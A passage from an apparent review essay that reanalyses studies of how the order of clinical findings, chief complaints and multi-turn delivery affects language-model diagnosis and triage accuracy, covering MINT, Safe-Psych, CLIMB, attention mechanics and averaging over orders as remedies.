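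These percentages seem to come from far fewer than 249 cases. They fit a sample of 36, with immediate answers in 22 of 25 laboratory-dependent cases and 5 of 11 others. With 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 45.5% runs from about 17% to 77%, so the estimated difference between the two kinds of disease is very imprecise.

The low figures for turns 5 and 10 are also weaker evidence than they appear. In MINT's nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at turn 3.7 on average. By turn 10 it had usually answered already, so the laboratory results had little chance to prompt a first answer. A fairer measure would count only the cases still unanswered when the results arrived. Still, when the results arrived at turn 2, the model gave its first answer at that turn in 75.0% of cases, much earlier than it usually does, so the results probably did prompt it to answer.

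### Where the 23.3 points come from

In their abstract, Fang and colleagues attribute the drop of up to 23.3% in MINT to premature commitment. In the appendix, they report the same figure for cases in which the question comes last, which makes premature commitment impossible. The drop would be a true order effect if it came from moving the laboratory results in these question-last cases, but not if it came from early answers. Such an effect would be larger than the 18-point gap between Llama 2 Chat's best and worst orders on pancreatitis.

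The appendix gives accuracy for four models with the laboratory results in each position, in percent:

| | Results at turn 2 | Results at turn 5 | Results at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question first, first answer** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| **Question first, last answer** | | | |
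| GPT-5-mini | 95.1 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| **Question last** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.9 |

Fang and colleagues don't explain which figures they subtracted, but only one pair for the same model differs by 23.3 points. With the laboratory results at turn 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.4% of the time when the question came last and 69.1% of the time at its first answer when the question came first. The difference comes from when the researchers asked the question, since the results were at turn 10 in both cases. The gap was 22.0 points with the results at turn 2, so holding them back didn't reduce it.

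We can measure the effect of order by comparing the three positions within a row. In the question-last setting, the largest difference is 3.3 points, or about eight cases, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three separate samples of this size would typically differ by about three points by chance. MINT therefore gives no good evidence that the position of the laboratory results matters when a model answers only after reading everything.

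The last answers in the question-first setting also come after all the evidence, but there Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 80.9% of cases with the laboratory results at turn 2 and 71.1% with them at turn 10. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, although it is the largest among several comparisons. It also goes against the advice to save the results for later.

Much of that difference comes from unanswered cases, which the researchers evidently counted as wrong in this table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 18 cases unanswered when the results came early and 32 when they came late. A model that does not answer immediately after receiving the results at turn 10 has no later turn to do so. The remaining difference could be a real order effect, but the model had also given different answers in earlier turns, and those may have influenced its last one.

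### When an answer is premature

Early laboratory results made GPT-5-mini answer sooner, but its first answers were about as accurate with the results at turn 2 as at turn 10. The effect may still differ between diseases. In dermatology, its first answer was right in 6 of 11 cases with early results and 10 of 11 with late ones, which fits the researchers' view that laboratory results can mislead a model when they aren't central to the diagnosis. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it did better with early results, getting 15 of 23 cases right, compared with 11 of 23 with late ones. Both specialties had too few cases for these differences to be reliable.

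A single laboratory result is sometimes enough to choose an answer. In a patient with abdominal pain, a very high lipase level points strongly to pancreatitis if the other options are appendicitis, diverticulitis and a kidney stone. Without those options, the result would be less conclusive, because other diseases can also raise lipase. Answering at that point is reasonable for a model, and a physician who saw the same four options might do the same. The question-first setting shows the options from the start, so early answers are probably more reasonable there than they would be in a clinic.

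Answer options may also encourage a model to pick one regardless of the evidence. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. The models received the whole case at once, so answering too early in the case can't explain these errors. In MINT, the same tendency could produce early answers that have little to do with laboratory results.

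Researchers can't call an answer premature without also knowing when the evidence became sufficient, and MINT doesn't mark that point. Human reviewers marked it in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, and their judgments of the same case had an average standard deviation of 0.84 turns. Even when the researchers allowed two turns of leeway, Qwen3-8B answered too early in 96.0% of cases. DeepSeek and the Kimi models gave no answer in 30.9% to 37.4% of cases.

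### Premature diagnoses in psychiatry

Psychiatrists seldom have a laboratory result that settles the diagnosis, so an early answer from a model is harder to justify. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduced Safe-Psych, a test based on 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has three to five sections. The presenting symptoms come first, followed by the psychiatric history, a psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant diagnoses.

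Two psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if it did, which section first made one possible. When both judged a note sufficient, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time. The researchers then gave the notes to nine models, one section at a time. The models had no list of answers to choose from, and each case ended as soon as the model gave a diagnosis.

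When the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, the models gave the vast majority of their diagnoses before the section the psychiatrists had chosen. This was partly because they were following instructions, but they could have asked for more information. When the first section was insufficient, GPT-5.4 asked for more in only about a quarter of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. When the prompt told the models to ask for whatever was missing, they made far fewer premature diagnoses but left many more patients undiagnosed.

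Models also had trouble judging whether they had enough information when they received the whole note at once and could decline to diagnose. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 70% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient, and declined to diagnose 14% of those whose notes were sufficient. Mistral-3.1-24B, a smaller open model, diagnosed 24% of the first group and declined to diagnose 58% of the second. Its caution seems to come mostly from a general tendency to decline, rather than from being better at detecting missing information.

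Accuracy fell when the models received the notes in sections instead of all at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with the full notes, and its accuracy fell the most. The sections always came in the same sequence, and a model that gave a diagnosis after the first section never received the others, so the drop isn't an order effect. Unlike GPT-5-mini in MINT, such a model couldn't revise its diagnosis.

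Presacan and colleagues also found that premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made at the section the psychiatrists had chosen. This supports waiting, but the two groups of diagnoses came from different patients. A model that usually diagnoses from the first section will match the psychiatrists' timing mainly for patients whose first section is conclusive, and those patients are probably easier to diagnose. To measure the benefit of waiting, researchers would have to let the model continue with the same patient and compare its first and last diagnoses.

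### Newer models and one clinician

In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) made that comparison with two newer models. The models read transcripts of 60 simulated emergency calls, two utterances at a time, and after each step either gave a diagnosis or deferred. A clinician with emergency medical technician certification did the same task.

| Accuracy (%) | First diagnosis | After the whole transcript |
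|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0 | 81.1 |
| Clinician | 68.3 | 90.0 |

Claude Opus 5 had no meaningful loss in accuracy when it committed early, since the difference of 2.8 points amounts to fewer than two of the 60 calls. GPT-6 Sol lost about six points. On 69 harder conversations from medical history-taking exams, each model's first diagnoses were two to three points less accurate than its final ones. These losses are much smaller than GPT-5-mini's in MINT, but the tasks differ too much to show that newer models are better at waiting.

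The clinician committed after 19% of the transcript on average, and gained 22 points by reading the rest. One person can't represent clinicians in general, but the result shows that premature commitment isn't unique to language models. The clinician also used the remaining evidence better than either model did.

In those transcripts, the conversation continued whether or not the model had settled on a diagnosis, so the missing evidence always arrived. Models do much worse when they have to ask for the evidence themselves. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test in which the model interviews a simulated patient for up to 20 turns, accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when the same models received a complete record. Depending on the model, 45% to 100% of the interviews ended before the limit. The models gathered only 10% to 37% of the structured information in the record. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate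 model at 42%, gathered 14% of it.

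## Triage and double diagnoses: the effect of what is said first

An emergency department triage nurse usually hears the patient's chief complaint first, then asks about the history and measures vital signs. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* that current language models give the complaint too much weight in triage. However, once the models had the whole conversation, moving the complaint from the beginning to the end made little difference. A study of simulated patients with two diseases gives better evidence that what is said first affects the final answer.

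### Five levels of urgency

The models in the triage study judged how urgently a patient needed care, rather than what disease the patient had. They used the Emergency Severity Index, the system in most US emergency departments, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment? If so, the level is 1.
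2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources, such as laboratory tests, a scan or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? None means level 5, and one means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult, that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the level is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

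*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) explains that the index therefore combines urgency with expected use of resources. The chief complaint and the first vital signs often answer the first two questions, while later answers mainly help the nurse predict resources, so some reliance on the opening is correct. For example, a patient who arrives unresponsive is at level 1 regardless of the rest of the history.

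### How weighted kappa scores a model

Srirag and colleagues compared each model's levels with those that hospital staff had recorded, using quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error expected by chance)

The error is the number of levels between the model's answer and the recorded one. Because it is squared, an answer two levels off counts four times as much as an answer one level off. The chance figure is the average squared error if the model's answers were assigned to the patients at random. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

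If five patients have true levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model assigns them 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, the squared errors are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, an average of 1.2. Assigning the same answers at random would give an average of 2.4, so kappa is 1 − 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. The model gets a moderate score although it is right about only two patients and never uses levels 1, 4 or 5.

### From the record to the conversation

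Privacy rules prevent researchers from obtaining real triage conversations, so the study used 425 simulated ones based on emergency records from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV. Of these, 375 came from a system built by Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (*TriageSim*, 2026), in which one language model plays the nurse, another plays the patient, and a third holds the record and supplies vital signs when the nurse asks. The other 50 came from the *ELICITED* system, which checks that each fact the patient discloses has a source in the record. Two emergency clinicians also wrote 50 conversations, although the published results seem to cover only about 40 of them.

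Six models assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns. A simulated conversation had about 20 turns on average. The models also assigned a level from each patient's complete structured record. This table gives kappa for the record and for the first and last of the five checkpoints:

| | Complete record | Simulated: first four turns | Simulated: all turns | Clinician-written: first four turns | Clinician-written: all turns |
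|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

Every model did worse on the simulated conversations than with the record, at all five checkpoints. Both Qwen models did clearly worse with the whole conversation than with only its first four turns, and the other four models showed no clear change.

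Agreement was lower with a whole conversation than with the record, but this can't be attributed to the order of the information because the two texts also differ in format and content. In *TriageSim*, the model playing the patient had the real patient's complaint and pain level but not the associated symptoms, so it made up much of the history. An emergency expert who read 50 of those conversations found almost the same warning signs as the model playing the nurse. This shows that the nurse model interpreted them correctly, but it doesn't test whether the conversations matched the real patients.

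Srirag and colleagues report that agreement also fell on the clinician-written conversations, but their figures don't consistently show this. After four turns, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.639 on those conversations, slightly more than its 0.629 on the complete records. The two sets cover different patients, and there are so few conversations that the 95% confidence interval around 0.639 runs from 0.43 to 0.80, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

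### Moving the chief complaint to the end

To find out which part of the conversation the models relied on, the researchers shuffled the turns of the simulated conversations in pairs, moved the first four turns to the end, deleted those four, or deleted various stretches of later turns. The next table shows how much each edit changed kappa after the models had read the whole edited conversation. Bold type marks changes in kappa whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

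| | Turns shuffled | Complaint moved to the end | Complaint deleted | First half of the later turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.025 | −0.018 | −0.019 | −0.011 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.022 | +0.004 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.001 | +0.013 | −0.010 | +0.002 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.016 | −0.034 | **−0.089** | +0.007 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | −0.016 | −0.020 | **−0.040** | −0.006 |
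| Qwen-3.5-9B | +0.018 | −0.026 | **−0.062** | −0.008 |

The first two columns show the effect of reordering the full prompt, and none of their twelve changes is clearly different from zero. If the models had anchored on the complaint because it came first, moving it to the end should have changed their agreement with the recorded levels. The results suggest that the models used the complaint's content regardless of its position.

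At the first checkpoint, when the model has only four turns, shuffling lowered kappa by 0.09 to 0.25. After shuffling, those turns usually no longer include the chief complaint and might instead contain a question about allergies and a blood-pressure reading. Srirag and colleagues take the drop as support for anchoring, but the model does worse because it has less useful information, which is not an order effect. The drop shrinks as the model gets more turns and is close to zero once it has them all.

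Even the complaint's content affected the models' accuracy only modestly. When the models had the rest of the conversation, deleting the complaint made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemma-4-31B, while the other three models clearly lost accuracy.

Deleting the later turns probably had almost no effect because they repeat much of the opening. A nurse who hears about chest pain, for example, goes on to ask when the pain began and whether it spreads. When the researchers asked the models to infer the complaint from the later turns alone, the answers were fairly close in meaning to the recorded complaint, averaging 0.66 to 0.72 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. If either part of a conversation is enough to reveal the problem, deleting one part will do little harm, and anchoring isn't needed to explain the result.

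These tests do not rule out an order effect. The researchers tried only one shuffled version of each conversation and report changes in kappa rather than the number of patients whose level changed. On the clinician-written conversations, GPT-5.5's kappa fell by 0.089 when the turns were shuffled and by 0.092 when the complaint came last. Each confidence interval has one end at or near zero, and these are two results among many, but they would be worth testing on a larger set.

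### Three clinicians who waited longer

In another experiment, the models could either assign a level at each checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation. Three clinicians did the same with 50 of the simulated conversations. The clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation, while most of the models usually answered after a quarter or half of the later turns.

The clinicians reached kappas of 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. (The paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the highest, but its results table lists 0.943.) Gemma-4-31B scored highest among the models, at 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215. The two smallest models scored almost zero.

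Answering early probably accounts for only a small part of this gap. When the models had to judge whole conversations, none scored above 0.457 on the full set of 425, so they would still have scored far below the clinicians if they had waited until the end.

The clinicians' scores also suggest that the simulated conversations contained enough information to recover the recorded level, despite the invented histories. But a kappa above 0.9 doesn't require identical answers. In a set balanced across the five levels, the squared error expected by chance is about 4, so a clinician who was one level off for a third of the patients would still score about 0.92. Some disagreement is to be expected because the recorded levels contain mistakes. *ELICITED* cites a study that classified 32.2% of more than five million emergency visits as mistriaged.

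Srirag and colleagues describe the three clinicians as experts, though their experience in emergency departments ranged from three months to two years. All three are co-authors of the paper, but they didn't see the recorded levels or the models' answers. They read every conversation in its original order, so the experiment can't show whether a different order would have changed their judgments.

The models made similar errors, assigning most patients to level 2 or 3 and underestimating the urgency of many level 1 patients. On the simulated conversations, they agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.71 to 0.73) much more than any of them agreed with the recorded levels. A shared tendency to choose the middle of the scale could produce this pattern regardless of the order of turns.

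### Growing confidence in the wrong level

Srirag and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and a probability of 1% has one of 4.6. On the simulated conversations, the average surprisal of the recorded level rose between the first and last checkpoints in all four models for which the researchers could measure it. It rose from 2.22 to 2.96 for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 8.45 to 10.27 for Gemma-4-31B.

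The researchers conclude that the models pick out relevant facts but fail to combine them into a correct judgment. To support the first part of this conclusion, they had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 list warning signs in the later turns. The two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients.

Rising surprisal fits poorly with simple anchoring. The models did adjust their probabilities, but on average the recorded level became less probable to them.

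Average surprisal can also rise without any change in the answers. Suppose a model is certain and correct about six patients out of ten, with a surprisal near 0 for each, and wrong about the other four, with a surprisal of 10 for each. The average is 4. If the model becomes more confident in its four wrong answers and their surprisal rises to 15, the average becomes 6. Something similar may have happened here. Gemma-4-31B agreed best with the recorded levels but had the highest surprisal, whereas giving all five levels equal probability would produce a surprisal of only 1.61. On the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three models and fell for one.

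The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. In a separate test, turning reasoning on slightly lowered all six models' agreement with the recorded levels after they had read a whole simulated conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement, for example, fell from 0.346 to 0.289. At the first checkpoint, however, GPT-5.5's agreement rose from 0.316 to 0.366. The researchers didn't repeat the shuffling or the moved complaint with reasoning on, so the influence of reasoning on order effects is unknown.

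### One patient, two diseases and two openings

A chief complaint is the first thing a nurse hears, but it also summarizes the problem, so a model may have good reason to rely on it. To separate the effect of position from the effect of content, researchers need two pieces of information whose order can be swapped. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLIMB* with simulated patients who have two diseases at once.

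*CLIMB* is a test in which one language model plays a doctor and interviews another that plays the patient. The doctor can ask up to 20 questions and must then pick all of the patient's diseases from a list. The doctor is told that there may be more than one disease and that it shouldn't stop after finding one. In the main test, none of the six models named exactly the right diseases in more than about 10% of interviews.

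In the main test's adult cases, the patient's opening complaint came from the more severe disease, so a model that favoured that disease might have been responding to severity rather than order. To rule this out, Kesmen and colleagues merged records from a public set of synthetic patients to create 195 patients, each with two equally severe diseases. They ran each interview twice, with the patient opening once with three findings from one disease and once with three from the other. Apart from the initial complaint, the opening findings belonged to only one of the two diseases.

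In an invented example, a patient has both pneumonia and anaemia. One interview opens with a cough, fever and chest pain on breathing, and the other with tiredness, pale skin and dizziness. The patient's record is the same in both interviews, and the doctor can learn the other symptoms by asking.

| Result across both openings | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the disease in the opening | 65% | 58% |
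| Named the other disease | 32% | 41% |
| Named both | 17% | 24% |
| Named only the disease in the opening | 47% | 33% |
| Named only the other disease | 15% | 17% |
| Named neither | 21% | 26% |

GPT-5.6 named the disease presented first about twice as often as the other one, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27 to 38). Gemma-4 showed the same effect, with a difference of 16 points (12 to 21).

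Swapping the openings, a method called counterbalancing, makes this result convincing. Pneumonia might be easier to recognise than anaemia, but each disease opens one of the patient's two interviews, so an easy disease raises both percentages equally. The difference between them must come from the opening. In the triage study, the complaint had no equivalent piece of information to swap with, and moving the complaint had no clear effect.

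### Why the other disease goes missing

The information given first has more influence (primacy), but this isn't a pure order effect, because the two interviews can uncover different facts. After hearing about a cough and fever, the doctor model may ask about breathing and never learn that the patient is pale. Physicians can make the same kind of choice. For example, emergency physicians tested less often for an embolism when the triage note mentioned heart failure.

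Some of *CLIMB*'s other interviews suggest that the choice of questions matters. Kesmen and colleagues tracked four open models as they interviewed 54 patients from the main test who had another disease as severe as the one in the opening. After each answer, a fresh copy of the model listed the diseases that the conversation so far supported. The opening disease was 8 points ahead of the other one at the start and 16 points ahead when the doctor model stopped. In 46% of the interviews, the other disease never appeared on the list before the doctor model stopped.

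The fresh copy had no access to the doctor model's suspected diagnosis, so the researchers attribute the growing gap to the questions. But the copy still read the opening first, so the order of the text could have influenced it too. A cleaner test would give a model all the findings for both diseases at once and vary only which disease's findings came first.

In a separate set of patients with respiratory diseases, GPT-5.6 read the complete record but named exactly the right pair of diseases in only 26% of two-disease cases. A simple statistical model trained on similar patients got 79% right from the same records, so incomplete evidence can't be the whole problem.

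Kesmen and colleagues describe the pattern as single-hypothesis tracking. They compare the models with an idealised doctor who treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that the probabilities of all the diseases add up to 1. If this doctor gives pneumonia a probability of 90%, anaemia can't rise above 10% unless pneumonia falls. This is a mistake when the patient has both, because evidence of anaemia doesn't make pneumonia less likely.

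The same assumption gives the idealised doctor little reason to keep looking. Suppose there are 49 possible diseases and the leading one has a probability of 95%. By the researchers' formula, the uncertainty that remains is at most

h(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(48) ≈ 0.57 bits

where h(0.05), about 0.29 bits, is the uncertainty about whether the leading diagnosis is right. If all 49 diseases were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 5.6 bits. No question can be expected to provide more information than the uncertainty that remains, so further questions seem hardly worth asking. A doctor who considered each disease separately would still be unsure about anaemia and would have a reason to ask about it.

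The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If it is correct, a second disease should make the first one harder to recognise. In the respiratory patients, GPT-5.6 named the same disease 8.3 percentage points less often when the patient also had another one, even with the complete record. The statistical model named it 3.6 points less often, presumably because the diseases' symptoms overlapped. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant when both models read a shorter, well-chosen set of findings.

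The swapped interviews allow a rough check of this explanation. If naming one disease were unrelated to naming the other, GPT-5.6 would have named both about 21% of the time (0.65 × 0.32). It named both 17% of the time. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the confidence interval includes 21%. For Gemma-4, the expected and actual figures are both 24%. The check can't rule the explanation out, because some patients are easier to diagnose than others, which would tend to raise the share with both diseases named.

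### Changing the opening, or asking more

Mentioning symptoms shared by both diseases early on can partly offset the effect. In another experiment, Kesmen and colleagues interviewed 97 patients twice with GPT-5.6, and both interviews with a patient started with a finding from the same disease. The next two symptoms belonged either to that disease alone or to both diseases. With the shared symptoms, the model named the second disease in 51% of interviews, compared with 37% without them, and it named the first about as often. But it named both diseases in only 32% of interviews, compared with 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

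Having the model ask more questions helped less. GPT-5.6 normally stopped after a median of seven questions, and in a further test the researchers made it continue to 20. For patients with two diseases, its working list then held an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses, and most of the diagnoses it added after its usual stopping point were wrong. GPT-5.6 and Gemma-4 ran with reasoning off, partly to limit costs, so these results don't show whether a model that reasons before each question would look for diseases other than the opening one.

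## Why the order of text affects a language model

Order could change a language model's diagnosis in at least four ways. The model may process a finding differently depending on what came before it, or it may do worse with a record arranged in an unfamiliar way. Both can happen when the model receives the whole record at once. When information arrives in steps, the model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones, and it may answer before it has seen the decisive finding. These effects can occur together, but each implies a different remedy.

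### Causal attention

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, weighting some more heavily than others. Causal attention uses only the token itself and the tokens before it.

If a record gives a high lipase level and then a scan showing gallstones, the model's representation of the scan can include the lipase result, but its representation of the lipase result cannot include the scan, which comes later. Putting the scan first reverses this, so the model bases its answer on different representations of the same two findings.

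If the prompt contains the record twice, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeated prompts on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models did not reason step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. This fits the explanation, because a model given a single copy has to process the options before it has read the question.

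When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the question helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which gives them a second copy. If this explains the result, order should affect diagnoses less when a model reasons before answering. The three models that read the 2,400 hospital records did not write out any reasoning.

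The remedy would be to give the model each patient's record twice. Leviathan and colleagues tested repetition on general knowledge, mathematics and list searches, so their results don't show how well it would work for diagnosis. Many of the hospital records would not have fit twice in the context windows of the three older models, but newer models have much larger ones. *PARTREP* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it repeats only selected key tokens. In a medical record, this selection would emphasise some findings over others, which could introduce a new bias.

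### Whether early information has an advantage

Causal attention is one reason order can matter, but it doesn't determine whether earlier or later information has more influence. Early tokens can influence everything after them, while the model processes late tokens with more context.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns in any order. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B, which use causal attention, recalled the lists almost perfectly but tended to start with the first words. A recurrent model, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary, also started at the beginning and recalled the early words best. T5 showed no preference for the early words. It has an encoder, in which each word can draw on the words before and after it, and a separate decoder that writes the answer.

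This suggests that processing text in one direction encourages primacy. However, T5 also differs from the other models in other ways, and starting with the first word is a weaker form of primacy than forgetting the last.

When the researchers trained GPT-2 and Llama to recall only the last few words, the models showed a recency effect. When they trained GPT-2 on both tasks, it recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. The same architecture can therefore favor the beginning or the end of a list, depending on the training task.

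In the hospital records, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed cholecystitis better when imaging came last, while OASST did better when imaging came first. Both models use causal attention and share the same base model, so causal attention alone can't explain the difference.

### The claim that order effects are unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that primacy is unavoidable in any model with causal attention. They make three assumptions:

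1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier token.
2. No token can draw on later tokens.
3. The model's output depends on the position of the tokens as well as their content.

They conclude that for some input, the model must give some answer a different probability when the input is reversed.

The third assumption nearly assumes the conclusion. Every useful model satisfies it, because "fever but no rash" and "rash but no fever" contain the same words and describe different patients. But a model that responds to word order within a sentence needn't respond to whether the examination comes before the blood tests. The theorem also guarantees a difference for only one pair of inputs, and that difference can be arbitrarily small. Wu and colleagues count any such difference as primacy, so even a recency effect would qualify.

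The paper argues that early information has a real advantage because earlier positions always receive more total attention. This holds if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first of three tokens then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33. But the proof cancels terms that are equal only in special cases such as this one. If the second token instead attends almost entirely to itself and the third almost entirely to the second, the second receives about 2 and the first only about 1.

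According to a second theorem, an irrelevant number placed before a question must influence the answer. The researchers estimate the minimum influence in a typical model at 3.2 nats, a unit of information. A choice among four diagnoses can carry at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, so 3.2 nats can't be the minimum for every task.

The paper's experiments are better evidence for primacy than its theorems. In 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, an irrelevant number had less influence the later it appeared in an eight-sentence passage. Among 289 people, the number had more influence when it came before the background information than after it. The researchers report an effect size of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the means and standard deviations they give imply about 0.8. The results may not carry over to diagnosis, because a reader should ignore an irrelevant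 number, whereas a physician has to weigh every finding.

The theorems don't address rereading or long reasoning. A model that does either still uses causal attention, so the first theorem formally applies to it. But everything the model writes comes after the complete record, so it could copy the findings into a standard list and base its diagnosis on that list. The theorem doesn't rule out that this would make the effect of the original order very small.

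### Averaging over several orders

One remedy is to run the model on the same record in several orders and average the probabilities it gives to each disease. If the model gives only a diagnosis, users can take the most common answer instead. This works whatever causes the order effect, as long as the model has the full record each time.

Wu and colleagues object that averaging over every possible order takes too much computation. Ten separate findings have 3,628,800 orders, but three blocks of results have only six, and Hager and colleagues ran all six on each of the 2,400 records. For longer lists, a random sample of orders gives an approximate average. By the formula in the paper, the typical error is at most 0.5/√k for k orders, which is 5 percentage points for 100 orders and 1 point for 2,500. The error would usually be smaller, because it reaches this limit only if the model switches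 between complete certainty and complete rejection.

The proof also doesn't cover a method that needs much less computation. Software can sort the record into one fixed order before the model reads it, so the model runs only once and the diagnosis doesn't depend on the order in which the results arrived. However, a fixed order doesn't ensure that the diagnosis is correct. With the usual order, Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 48% of the patients with pancreatitis, while its accuracy averaged over the six orders was about 57%.

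That 57% is the average accuracy to expect from an order chosen at random. A vote that takes the most common of the six answers could be more or less accurate, depending on whether the errors fell on the same patients, which can't be determined from the published accuracies. A vote also can't correct an error that the model makes in every order. Llama 2 Chat got at most 48.3% of the cholecystitis cases right in any order, so a vote would probably not have helped much there.

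Running the model on several orders also lets a physician identify fragile diagnoses, those that change with the order, and check them more carefully.

### The usual order of a medical record

Clinical notes usually give the history first, then the examination, then the test results. A model trained on text in this order may have learned to use the history to interpret what follows, and may do worse when the tests come first. If so, accuracy should be highest in the usual order and lower in most others.

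Indirect support for this comes from outside medicine. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on five tasks, each with and without worked examples in the prompt. They changed the order of the sentences, passages or answer options the model had to compare. Reordering lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, in 16 of 20 comparisons, raised it in two and left it unchanged in two. The largest fall was seven points, when GPT-4o mini had to choose the answer a person would prefer. On medical exam questions, shuffling the options lowered the score by two points for GPT-4o mini and by less than one for GPT-4o.

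Shuffling lowered scores more often than it raised them, so the effect of order was probably not random. The researchers suggest that shuffled text is unfamiliar to the models. But some of the tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, have no conventional order to disturb. The models may instead have seen the original test questions during training, a possibility the researchers also consider. In the passage task, shuffling could also move empty entries from the end of the list into the middle, which may have lowered scores for a different reason.

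The results from hospital records don't support the familiarity explanation. The usual order wasn't the best for any of the four diseases in any of the three models. But this isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because it would happen about 11% of the time (5/6 to the power of 12) if all six orders were equally good and the 12 results were independent. Hospital records are also private, so these models may have learned their conventions from textbooks and published case reports instead.

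A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same notes, one with the test results first and one with the history first. If the explanation is right, each copy should do better on new patients whose records follow the order it was trained on. In that case, the remedy is to keep records in the conventional order, which takes almost no effort.

### The model's own earlier answers

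In a conversation, a language model's earlier replies become part of its input. An early diagnosis could therefore act like the anchor in the belief-adjustment model of human judgment, even after the user provides the remaining findings.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces and tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models performed 39% worse on average when they received one piece per turn than when they received the original instruction. They kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single prompt.

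Most of the loss must come from spreading the information over several turns rather than from the order of the pieces. The researchers had already discarded instructions on which performance fell by more than 20% when the pieces were shuffled within one prompt.

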